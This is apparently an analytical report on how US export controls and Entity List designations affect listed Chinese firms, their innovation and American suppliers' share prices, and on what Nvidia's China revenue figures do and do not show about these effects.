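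Revenue fell in every industry group, and fastest in electronics and computers. Employment fell sharply within a year at computer firms but not, on average, at firms in other industries. Costs rose at electronics firms, which would fit a switch to more expensive or less suitable components. Assets and debts did not change significantly at electronics or computer firms, and Albertson and colleagues suggest state support may have protected these firms.

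### Firms without enough accounts

The MITRE researchers began with 1,227 listed Chinese firms. Orbis had some financial data for 660 of them. Only 149, or 12% of the original group, had enough for the analysis, which required at least three years of accounts after a firm's listing.

This requirement nearly guarantees the finding that listing does not threaten survival, because a firm that closed within two years could not enter the sample. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also cannot distinguish a firm that went out of business from one that stopped reporting because it no longer wanted foreign credit.

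Taking logarithms also presumably removes firms' worst years from the estimates, because negative numbers have no logarithm. The solvency estimate would lose years in which a firm owed more than it owned, which makes its solvency ratio negative, and the profit estimate would lose years in which it made a loss. The results therefore provide little evidence that profits and solvency held up.

The missing firms could bias the revenue estimate in either direction. The true average loss is larger than 58% if most of them collapsed, but smaller if most found Chinese lenders and state customers and stopped publishing accounts.

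The three-year requirement also excludes every firm that BIS listed in 2023 or 2024. By the study's count, BIS added 183 Chinese firms in 2023 and 308 in 2024, so the sample leaves out most of the listings made since the October 2022 chip controls.

### Did the listing cause the losses?

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that BIS was more likely to list productive and heavily subsidised Chinese companies. If these companies would otherwise have grown faster than their competitors, the MITRE estimate understates the damage. Listed and unlisted firms in the MITRE study followed similar paths before the listings, which supports the comparison, but firms' accounts do not show the military or surveillance contracts that may have led BIS to list them.

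Some firms face several restrictions at once. The Treasury bars American investment in certain Chinese companies, and some firms are also on the Pentagon's list. A fall in revenue after a firm is added to the Entity List may partly reflect these other measures.

Unlisted competitors may pick up the business that listed firms lose, which would make the gap between the two groups too wide. This bias is probably small, because the comparison group has 2,131 firms, about 15 for every listed one, and the gains would be spread thinly unless a few competitors took most of them.

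A bigger concern is that a corporate group can move business from a listed company to an unlisted affiliate, so the listed company's accounts overstate the group's loss. Suppose a group makes all its sales, worth 100, through one company. After BIS lists that company, the group moves 50 of those sales to an unlisted affiliate and loses another 8. The listed company's revenue falls by 58%, but the group's falls by only 8%. Groups have had time to make such transfers. AllSides' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* (2025) reports that BIS listed the server maker Inspur in 2023 and six of its subsidiaries only in March 2025.

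Hayakawa and Yang's results fit this explanation. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and counted a company as sanctioned if BIS had listed any part of its group. Total income did not change significantly. One year after listing, it was about 8% lower than at similar companies (95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, −18% to +4%). The 35% fall in the MITRE study is well outside that range.

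Total assets fell by about 6%, but even that result disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used the Callaway and Sant'Anna method. The disagreement with the MITRE study may have other causes too. Publicly traded companies are usually larger and can raise money more easily, and counting whole groups as sanctioned includes some companies that the listing barely affected. The 58% figure is therefore better evidence about the firms that BIS names than about the corporate groups behind them.

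Subsidies can hide some of the remaining losses, because a subsidised company may report a steady profit while Chinese taxpayers bear part of the cost. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to sanctioned companies rose by about a quarter in the year of listing, though the increase was no longer significant a year later. The extra money went mainly to companies whose licence applications BIS presumes it will deny. Companies whose applications BIS reviews case by case built up their inventories by about 15% instead, probably because they expected tighter rules.

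### Research after the 2007 rule on military use

The strongest evidence that export controls can increase Chinese research comes from a 2007 BIS rule that required licences for certain ordinary goods when the exporter knew they were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 customs codes, but BIS dropped 18 after a review.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only dropped ones. This comparison is better than most because BIS had considered restricting both sets of goods. It isn't perfect, since BIS looked at military usefulness and foreign availability when it decided which goods to drop.

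The share of firms importing restricted goods from the United States fell by 18 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Imports from other countries did not make up the difference. Research then increased:

| Measure | Change at exposed importers |
|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49% |
| All patent applications | +41% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65% |
| Number of inventors | +30% |
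| Sales | −3.4%, significant only at the 10% level |

Few of these firms applied for patents, so the 41% increase amounts to only roughly one extra application per firm every ten years. The share of firms with any R&D spending rose by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 32%. When Liu and colleagues compared exposed firms with more closely matched ones, the increase in patents remained significant but the increase in R&D spending did not.

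Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also responded. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm each year, while their other patents did not change significantly. But Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. Firms that had developed substitutes by then would be more likely to appear in those invoices, which could exaggerate the increase.

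The 2007 rule is also an imperfect guide to the current controls. It restricted goods such as lathes, ball bearings and nylon yarn, and let exporters keep supplying civilian customers. A lathe is much easier to replace than an advanced AI chip.

### Research after recent listings

Studies of the Entity List reach conflicting results. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* uses data on publicly traded Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022 and finds that R&D and patent applications rose at those added to the list. Hayakawa and Yang study similar companies over nearly the same years and find no statistically significant change in R&D. They estimate a fall of about 5% in the year a company was added, with a confidence interval from −12% to +3%, which makes a large immediate increase unlikely.

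Hayakawa and Yang think some earlier studies found an increase in R&D because those studies measured it as a share of assets. If a company spends 10 on research and has assets of 100, the share is 10%. If its assets fall to 94 and its research budget stays the same, the share rises to 10.6%. Dividing by revenue can mislead even more, because a 58% fall in revenue would raise a constant research budget from 10% of revenue to almost 24%. This does not explain why some studies found more patents.

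*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. It matched those that BIS had listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms that had similar patent histories. The listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to the matched firms, or by 14% after adjusting for quality.

The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed more patents after they were listed. This may explain much of why studies disagree, because the average result depends on the share of sampled firms with American partners. Firms with large patent portfolios also suffered less, which suggests that listing most harms companies that still rely on others for ideas.

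The China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the US Justice Department began in 2018, may also have caused some of the lost collaboration, because it discouraged American scientists from working with Chinese partners. Cao and colleagues control for changes that affected a whole industry in a given year, but within each industry the campaign would have affected firms with American partners most.

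Unlisted firms in the same fields as listed ones also filed somewhat fewer patents. Filings rose among firms in fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields build on, much as they did among the suppliers after the 2007 rule. A study of listed firms alone would miss both effects.

### What patent counts measure

A count of patent applications gives equal weight to a new chip design and a minor change to a chip's packaging. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a simpler type of Chinese patent, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. To adjust for quality, the World Bank researchers counted how often later patents cited each patent within three years and divided that count by the average for similar patents. Nine patents with two citations each would count as six if similar patents averaged three citations.

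The choice of patent office can also change the result. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in fields that US restrictions affected, and that Chinese firms filed fewer applications abroad. A company that expects to lose foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, even if it does just as much research.

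Chinese filings avoid this problem but are harder to compare with those of other countries. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that patent families, which link filings for the same invention in different countries, capture only 1% of patents at China's office. Cao and colleagues count each invention once, at its first filing, so a drop in filings at foreign offices affects their total less.

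Secrecy is harder to correct for. Patent offices publish applications, so a company that has found a way around an export control has a good reason not to patent it. Patents also appear later than the research behind them, so research spending is a better measure of a company's immediate response.

More research spending doesn't necessarily mean more progress, though. A company that loses an American component may have to pay its engineers to redesign a product it already sells. It can then do more research while shrinking, and may file patents on the new design even if the product is no better than before.

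Huawei shows how easily the figures can mislead. Its sales and profit suffered after BIS listed it in May 2019, but its R&D spending kept growing, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang:

| | R&D spending |
|---|---|
| 2015 | ¥59.6 billion |
| 2018 | ¥101.5 billion |
| 2019 | ¥131.6 billion |
| 2022 | ¥161.5 billion |

Huawei's research spending was 59% higher in 2022 than in 2018, but that increase alone is poor evidence that sanctions made the company do more research. Spending had been growing by about 19% a year before the listing and grew by only 12% a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about ¥206 billion in 2022. Few companies keep up 19% growth indefinitely, so the listing may not explain the whole shortfall.

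### Whether AI and chip companies resemble the average

The average firm in the MITRE study is much smaller than the companies that matter most for AI. Huawei's research spending in 2018 was about 145 times that firm's revenue. Companies of Huawei's size probably had no influence on the averages. The standard deviation of employment among the listed firms is 373, and a single year of data from a company with 20,000 employees would have raised it to at least 700, so either the sample contains no such company or the researchers limited extreme values.

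Large chip companies also have advantages that a firm with 637 employees lacks. They can expect state support, and BIS approved most applications to supply SMIC in the months after it was added to the Entity List. The Wire China describes the memory maker YMTC as heading for a record stock market flotation despite US sanctions and export controls. This is evidence that a restricted company can grow during an AI boom, when memory prices are high, but not that the restrictions did it no harm.

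Chinese AI chip makers are a special case because the restrictions on Nvidia's products bring them customers, while a listing makes it harder to get their own chips made. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies' share of the country's AI chip market would rise to 50% in 2026. A company can gain customers this way even if its chips are worse than they would have been without the controls.

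The MITRE study could not measure this effect even with more chip companies in its sample. The October 2022 rule affected both listed and unlisted firms, so comparing the two removes any effect common to both. Albertson and colleagues therefore say their results do not cover product controls. To estimate the effects of those controls, researchers would have to compare Chinese chip companies with similar ones in other countries. But those companies have different subsidies and customers, and may themselves have gained or lost business because of the controls.

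## Share price reactions of suppliers and rivals

Share prices can react to an export control within minutes, while company accounts can take a year or more to show its effect. Researchers have used share prices to estimate how much the controls cost American suppliers and whether Chinese companies gain. The best-known estimate is that restrictions on Chinese customers took about $130 billion off the market value of American companies. The evidence that suppliers' shares fell is fairly good, but the dollar total is much less reliable.

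### How an event study works

A share that drops by 4% after an announcement might have dropped anyway, because the whole market fell that day. An event study tries to remove this ordinary movement. The analyst uses data from before the event to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, predicts its return for each day around the event, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

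abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share responds when it does. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. Take an invented share with an α of 0 and a β of 1.5:

| | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
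|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of announcement | +1.0% | +1.5% | −1.5% | −3.0% |
| One day later | −2.0% | −3.0% | −3.5% | −0.5% |
| Two days later | +0.4% | +0.6% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Total | −0.6% | −0.9% | −3.9% | −3.0% |

The share's daily returns add up to −3.9%, but market movements would normally account for 0.9 percentage points of that fall, so the estimated effect of the announcement is −3.0%. Ending the measurement a day earlier would have given an estimate of −3.5%.

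The analyst should estimate α and β from a period that ends well before the event, so that rumours of the event do not affect the estimates. In the main study of American suppliers, Crosignani and colleagues use the period from 150 to 50 trading days before each announcement. They also replace the simple formula with two models by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. The three-factor model accounts for how small companies' shares often move differently from large companies', and cheap shares from expensive ones. The five-factor model also accounts for differences in companies' profitability and investment.

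### American suppliers after a customer is listed

Crosignani and colleagues used FactSet Revere, a database of business relationships, to find American companies that were selling to Chinese organisations when BIS added those customers to one of its lists. Their paper, revised in February 2025, covers 250 such events from 2010 to 2022. The events involve 156 suppliers, because some had several listed customers or a customer that BIS listed more than once.

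Suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5%, relative to the three-factor prediction, between the announcement and 20 trading days later. Most of the fall came in the first few days. The paper tracks prices from ten days before the announcement, and the result depends on whether those days count:

| | Ten days before | Announcement to day 20 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor model | −1.1% | −2.5% | −3.6% |
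| Five-factor model | −0.7% | −2.7% | −3.4% |

*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025), a later paper on investment funds, puts the suppliers' loss at 3.6%. That figure differs from the earlier one because it covers the whole period, but both describe the same price movements.

Whether to include the earlier days depends on whether news of the listings leaked. Crosignani and colleagues see no evidence of abnormal returns before the announcements, and their five-factor estimate for those days is not significant. But for the three-factor estimate, the spread of results implies a 95% confidence interval from −2.1% to −0.1%, which just excludes zero. Some investors may have known about the listings in advance, or BIS may tend to list companies when relations with China are already getting worse.

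A single supplier's reaction is very weak evidence. The standard deviation of abnormal returns after the announcement is 10.3 percentage points, four times the average fall, and in a quarter of events the supplier's shares gained more than 2.4%. Averaging 250 events removes much of this noise and gives an interval of about −3.8% to −1.2% for the average abnormal return.

Even that interval is too narrow if the events are not independent. When BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the event fell on the same day for many of Huawei's American suppliers, and any other news that month affected them together. The United States had raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods days earlier. The event study compares suppliers with the overall stock market, so tariff news that hurt exporters to China more than other firms would look like an effect of the listing.

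### From 2.5% to $130 billion

Crosignani and colleagues convert the 2.5% fall into an average loss of $857 million per supplier. They multiply this by the 156 suppliers to get $133.7 billion, which they report as $130 billion.

The $857 million figure implies that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion ($857 million ÷ 0.025). Applying the average percentage to the average value works only if large and small companies lost about the same percentage. Suppose nine companies are worth $10 billion each and a tenth company is worth $910 billion. If the nine small ones lose 3% each and the large one loses nothing, the average fall is 2.7% and the average value is $100 billion. Multiplying the two averages by ten companies gives a total loss of $27 billion, but the true loss is only $2.7 billion. If the large company had lost a larger percentage than the others, the method would have underestimated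 the total.

The suppliers differ greatly in size, with average assets of $15 billion but a median of only $1.9 billion. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 paper from the US Census Bureau, also finds a skewed size distribution among companies that export controlled products. A few very large companies therefore largely determine the average value, while every event counts equally in the average percentage.

Multiplying by 156 suppliers is also questionable, because it counts only one loss per company. If each of the 250 events cost $857 million, the total would be $214 billion. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since the confidence interval for the percentage fall alone gives totals from about $65 billion to $200 billion.

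A better method would multiply each company's abnormal return by its own market value and add up the results. This avoids the assumption about size but adds noise. For a company worth $1 trillion, one standard deviation of abnormal returns is about $100 billion, so an unusually good or bad month for a single very large company could change the total. The study probably can't support any precise dollar figure. The abstract published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in January 2026 referred to sizable losses without giving a total.

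*US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, nevertheless cites the figure as evidence that efforts to stay ahead of China in advanced chips are backfiring. But the study behind the figure covers restrictions on named customers, most of them in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment. It does not measure the effect of the country-wide chip rules that began in October 2022.

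### Why the fall may be temporary

A share price can fall even when investors don't expect lower profits. Fund managers might sell an affected share because their clients dislike it, or because they don't want to report owning it. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that actively managed American funds cut their holdings of affected suppliers in the month of the announcement. Within three months they were also selling shares in other companies that exported to China. Passive funds, which track an index, did not sell.

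These funds also lost money. When export controls hit a fund's holdings, having an extra 2.5% of its portfolio in affected shares lowered its return that month by 0.22 percentage points compared with funds of the same style. The affected shares explain only part of this, since a 3.6% fall in 2.5% of a portfolio lowers its return by only 0.09 points. The estimated effect after adjusting for all five factors is also 0.09 points, so the rest of the 0.22 points probably came from other shares in the same portfolios.

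The September 2026 revision of *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* adds the finding that affected suppliers' share prices later recover. The researchers suggest that the pressure to sell faded or that investors began to require a higher return for holding these shares. If selling pressure caused the fall, much of the $130 billion was a temporary discount.

A higher required return would also lower the price without any change in expected profits. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. If they require a 10% return, they will pay $100 for it today. If the risk of further controls makes them require 12.8%, they will pay only $97.50. The price falls by 2.5% at once and then rises faster than it would have before.

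Licences may also explain some of the recovery. BIS approved most applications to supply Huawei and SMIC in the months before May 2021. Few suppliers would have known twenty trading days after a listing whether they could keep their customers.

### Lost customers and lower revenue

If profits recovered along with share prices, the controls would have done little lasting harm to suppliers. Accounts suggest that they did some. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after it:

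| Measure | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Cash flow, relative to assets | About 20% below its average level |
| Profit before interest and tax, relative to assets | About 25% below its average level, significant only at the 10% level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also reduced their term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods.

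The accounts are not a fully independent check on the share prices, because the researchers used share prices to decide which listings to study. If BIS listed parts of a Chinese group several times, they kept the supplier only if its shares had fallen most after the first listing. This removed 17 of 156 cases. The rule was meant to leave out listings of minor subsidiaries, but it also tends to keep suppliers that were about to have a bad year for other reasons. Crosignani and colleagues report similar but noisier results without the rule.

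The relationship data show that suppliers withdrew from China more widely than the law required. After one of their customers was listed, they ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list. The researchers think suppliers feared that those customers would resell goods to listed firms or be listed next. But affected suppliers ended only about one such relationship every two years on average, so the increase amounts to perhaps one more every three or four years.

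Suppliers also found fewer new Chinese customers. The coefficients in the revised paper are −0.472 and −0.523, which correspond to falls of 38% and 41%. The paper and Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, put the fall at 60–68%, which appears to be a calculation error. Converting the coefficients without their minus signs gives increases of 60% and 69%.

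American suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers at home or in allied countries within three years. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%, while their number of American customers did not change significantly. Chinese customers made up only 9.4% of the average supplier's customer list, so lost Chinese business cannot easily explain the whole drop. The estimate is imprecise, but if it is right, suppliers also lost customers outside China. The controls might have caused some of those losses, for example by leaving suppliers with less money to spend on sales, but general weakness at these companies could also explain them.

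*CTRL+EXP+DEL* offers some evidence of wider effects. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American companies exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

FactSet Revere is also limited by its sources, which are company filings, websites, press releases and news reports. A supplier that keeps a Chinese customer but stops mentioning it in public may appear to have ended the relationship. Suppliers that fear political attention would behave this way.

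### Chinese suppliers gain from some controls

Listed Chinese firms replaced suppliers faster than American companies replaced customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that these Chinese firms ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed roughly 50–60% more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. These results come from only 211 annual observations of firms, and the number of suppliers does not measure their quality. The large falls in revenue in the MITRE study suggest that many of the replacements were worse or more expensive.

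Suppliers in allied countries that already sold to a listed Chinese firm also seem to have benefited. Their revenue rose by 14–17% relative to that of similar companies, which fits the strong European and Japanese equipment exports in the customs data. But one Chinese customer would rarely account for that much of a company's revenue, so growth in the chip industry probably contributed.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found in an event study that American suppliers of newly listed firms lost value, while Chinese suppliers of the same firms gained. They conclude that investors expected the Chinese suppliers to take over the Americans' sales. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but its result agrees with the relationship data. Investors may still have thought the Chinese products were worse, since a company can make more money from a worse product if its customers have lost the alternative.

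BIS published the October 2022 rule on a Friday, and Chinese chip companies' shares fell the following Monday. The AI chip designer Cambricon fell by more than 8% and the memory chip company GigaDevice by 8.8%, according to KrASIA's *China chip sector shares tumble on US export curbs*. TechCentral reports that the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent also fell sharply.

Cambricon's shares fell even though the rule also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, which should have sent customers to Chinese designers. The same rule restricted TSMC and Samsung from making advanced chips for those designers, and required Americans to get a licence before working for certain Chinese chip companies. Investors seem to have decided that the loss of manufacturing would outweigh the benefit of less competition. An Entity List addition usually restricts one company and leaves its Chinese suppliers free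 to grow, whereas a country-wide rule can restrict them all.

These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, and market holidays make them hard to convert. Mainland Chinese exchanges had been closed for a holiday the week before, so Monday's prices also reflected a week of foreign news. Taiwan's exchange was closed on the Monday. Zou (2022), in *China's Semiconductor Stocks in a Tailspin After U.S. Tightened Export Controls*, reports that TSMC's shares fell 8.33% on Tuesday, which cut its market value by about $30 billion. That loss is almost a quarter the size of the New York Fed's total for 156 American suppliers, which excludes TSMC because it is Taiwanese. TSMC also makes up a large part of Taiwan's share index, so subtracting the index's return would remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

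The share price reaction of American suppliers to the October rule probably understates its effect. Asia Times' *Chip war policy hurting US firms more than China* (2022) notes that the shares of companies likely to be affected had already fallen because of earlier restrictions and a downturn in the chip industry. Nvidia had learned in August that it needed licences for its best chips, so an event study that starts in October misses whatever investors had already priced in.

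### The H20 requirement of April 2025

The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 is a better event because it came as a surprise. Benzinga's *Chipwrecked Nvidia's export ban triggers ETF meltdown and one big winner* reports a rise of more than 13% in a fund designed to gain 2% for every 1% that Nvidia's shares fall in a day. This implies that the shares were down by at least 6.5%. Shares in AMD, whose MI308 chip also needed a licence, fell by 6%.

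Choosing a comparison is still difficult. The requirement also applied to AMD, so the difference between the two companies' returns, about half a percentage point, does not measure the effect on Nvidia. An index of chip companies has the same problem because it contains both. A broad market index is less affected, but new American tariffs were moving shares everywhere sharply that month, and estimates of β from calmer months may have been a poor guide to how Nvidia's shares would normally respond to such moves.

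Nvidia announced the requirement together with a large write-down of H20 inventory, so investors learned about the rule and the company's estimate of its immediate cost at once. This makes it hard to separate their view of future sales in China from their reaction to the write-down.

### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is a much worse event. Nvidia's shares closed at $156.14 on Monday 16 November, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 16* (2026). Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) gives the previous close as $162.90, so the shares fell by 4.15%. The estimated effect of the rule can be negative or positive depending on the benchmark:

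| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Nvidia's return minus the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, with β = 1 | −1.92% | −2.2 points |
| S&P 500, with β = 2 | −1.92% | −0.3 points |
| Nasdaq Composite, with β = 1 | −2.49% | −1.7 points |
| SOX index of chip companies, with β = 1 | −5.3% | +1.2 points |

The SOX figure comes from *KI-Chips*, an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de. The rule affected other chip companies too, so the figure suggests only that Nvidia did less badly than they did that day, not that the rule helped it. Comparing Nvidia with the S&P 500 avoids most of that problem, but then any other bad news about chips would look like an effect of the rule.

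If Nvidia had about 24 billion shares, as it did in 2025, the highest and lowest estimates differ by about $130 billion in market value. The choice of benchmark for one company on one day can therefore change the estimate by about as much as the whole New York Fed total. The −2.2 points are also well within ordinary variation, because the 21-day standard deviation among the New York Fed's suppliers corresponds to about 2.2 points a day if daily returns are independent.

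There was plenty of other news. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former manager of Megaspeed. The main events around the rule were:

| Date | News affecting Nvidia |
|---|---|
| Week before the rule | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | BIS publishes the rule; analysts lower their price targets; media report that Nvidia does not plan to bring Huang back |
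| 17 November | Nvidia reports its results and says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Trump is due to meet Xi Jinping |
| 23 November | BIS lists Megaspeed |
| 25 November | The rating agency S&P warns that it may downgrade Nvidia |

A short window includes less of this news, but even one day is too long here. Intraday prices might help, but those in Financiarul are hard to reconcile. They show Nvidia down 3.41% before the market opened, yet opening only $0.30 below Friday's close. Financiarul rightly warns that these prices do not show how much of the movement the rule caused.

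A short window also misses any part of the effect that investors already expected. Days before the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of slowing down tighter export controls, according to finanzen.at's *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips* (2026). If a rule would lower a $100 share to $90, and investors think there is a 60% chance of it, they will already have lowered the price to about $94. When the rule is published, the price drops from $94 to $90, or 4.3%, although the full effect is 10%.

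Huang's resignation may have changed that probability too. He had been a prominent opponent of tighter controls, and the Megaspeed affair strengthened the case for them. Part of the fall in Nvidia's shares after he resigned could therefore be an early effect of the rule, and the rest a reaction to losing its founder as chief executive, but there is no way to separate the two using share prices.

A longer window would include more of the anticipation but also far more unrelated news. By 25 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen about 27% that month, according to *US-Exportregeln für KI-Chips* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 was at one point that day more than 20% below its peak, so much of the decline was part of a wider fall in technology shares.

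The summit also makes the share price reaction harder to interpret. If investors thought Trump might relax the rule in a deal with Xi, they would have reacted less than they would to a rule they expected to last. A small fall could mean that investors expected the rule to cost Nvidia little, or that they doubted it would last.

An analyst could better judge whether the rule caused the falls by comparing many companies. If it did, suppliers with more business in Southeast Asian data centres should have lost more than otherwise similar suppliers, whereas news about Huang should matter mainly to Nvidia. This comparison would require figures on each company's sales to those data centres, and it would miss any loss common to all the companies.

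### Profit is not national security

Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so they can show the cost of a control to a company's owners. They do not show how much technology China loses. Consider three invented cases in which an American company may no longer sell a machine to a Chinese factory:

| What happens next | American company loses | Chinese factory loses |
|---|---|---|
| No other company makes the machine | A sale | A machine |
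| A Dutch competitor supplies it | A sale | Nothing |
| An American customer on the waiting list buys it | Nothing | A machine |

The American company's shares should fall by about the same amount in the first two cases, even though the control works in only one of them. In the third case the control works, but the shares should hardly move. AI chips may be close to this third case when demand exceeds supply. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. If Kress is right, the rule could take a large amount of computing power away from Chinese users without making Nvidia's shareholders poorer.

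Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, thinks the losses matter for national security. In *Back & Forth 5*, a published debate, he argues that the controls harm the companies whose technology they are meant to protect and push China towards independence. But he also says that judging the controls would require evidence on how far China gets around them and how much they speed up Chinese innovation, and that little such evidence exists.

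Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS, a Washington think tank, accept in the same debate that the controls cost American companies sales. They argue that the important questions are where these companies stand relative to foreign competitors and whether China would have advanced faster without the controls. A fall in American share prices is consistent with either side's view of China's progress.

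Lower profits could still weaken American technology if companies responded by investing less. This is the strongest link between the share price evidence and the controls' strategic aim, and the New York Fed study gives it only limited support. The study found that affected suppliers employed fewer people but did not significantly reduce capital spending. However, capital spending covers buildings and equipment, while a chip designer such as Nvidia invests mainly in research staff. A proper test would compare R&D spending at affected and unaffected suppliers.

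## What chip companies report about sales to China

Nvidia's investor reports name specific products that customs statistics group with billions of cheaper chips. They show how much the company lost on unsold H20s and how much it earned from licensed chips in China. They also divide revenue by region, but those figures are based on who bought the chips, and the chips can end up elsewhere.

### Nvidia's China revenue since 2023

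Nvidia now assigns revenue to regions by the location of the buyer's headquarters. The table gives its revenue from mainland China and Hong Kong, taken from *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to January 2026, and from Nvidia (2026), its report for the quarter to July. The figures for some of the shorter periods are one total minus another.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
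|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20.2% |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19.2% |
| February to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 21.9% |
| May to July 2025 | $4.0 billion | 8.5% |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | $6.0 billion | 4.8% |
| February to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 5.6% |
| May to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8.2% |

These figures begin almost four months after the October 2022 rule, so they cannot show whether it reduced Nvidia's sales. They cover the October 2023 rule, which restricted the A800 and H800, but any effect is hard to see. Nvidia's revenue from China doubled the following year, when it was selling the H20 instead, and China's share of total revenue hardly changed because sales elsewhere grew about as fast.

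The effect of the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 is much easier to see. China revenue fell by 59% from one quarter to the next, while revenue from everywhere else rose by 24%. If China revenue had also risen by 24%, it would have reached $12.0 billion, so the estimated loss is $8.0 billion in three months. That may be too high, because Chinese companies had reason to order early, and their purchases in the quarter to April were well above the previous year's average of $6.3 billion a quarter. Measured against that average, the estimated loss is $2.3 billion.

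Much of the remaining revenue has little to do with AI chips in China. Chinese companies spent $4.0 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to July 2025, but according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia sold no H20s to China in that quarter and essentially no data-centre chips there in the next.

Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies in the quarter to July 2026 are harder to explain. Nvidia says that shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. That is at most $0.9 billion, which leaves about $7.0 billion of other sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia's products outside data centres, such as chips for gaming and workstations, brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide.

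Unless Chinese companies bought 97% of those, they must also have bought other data-centre products. They may have bought networking equipment, or processors for data centres abroad, a route that BIS moved to close in May 2026. Chinese server makers may also have bought chips for foreign customers. Nvidia does not publish a breakdown, so the rise in China revenue to $7.9 billion is weak evidence that China itself gained computing power.

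### Write-downs, licensed sales and forecasts

In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. Such a charge reflects what a company has spent or committed to spend, which can differ greatly from the sales it has lost. If Nvidia would have sold those chips for twice their cost, it lost $9 billion of revenue on them. If it had held no inventory and made no commitments, it would have recorded no charge, even if it had lost the same customers.

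Write-downs are also provisional. Nvidia later sold some of its H20 stock outside China, for a benefit that Fortune puts at $180 million.

A smaller charge of $0.4 billion, for the H200 in the first half of 2026, arose because the Chinese government restricted sales that the US government had licensed. Adding the two charges would therefore attribute some of the cost of Chinese policy to US export controls.

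Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026. About 2% of this, or $2.4 billion, came from licensed Hopper products in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper generation, although news reports often treat it as H200 sales. The earlier estimate of 96,000 H200s, at $25,000 each, is therefore too high if some of the revenue came from other Hopper chips.

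Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter the mainland. At the same price they would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the sales Nvidia recorded. Nvidia may not yet have counted those chips as sold, or the report may overstate their number. Several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each, which fits Nvidia's figure better.

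Revenue also overstates what Nvidia earned from these sales. The H200s must go through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25% tariff that Nvidia has been unable to pass on to customers.

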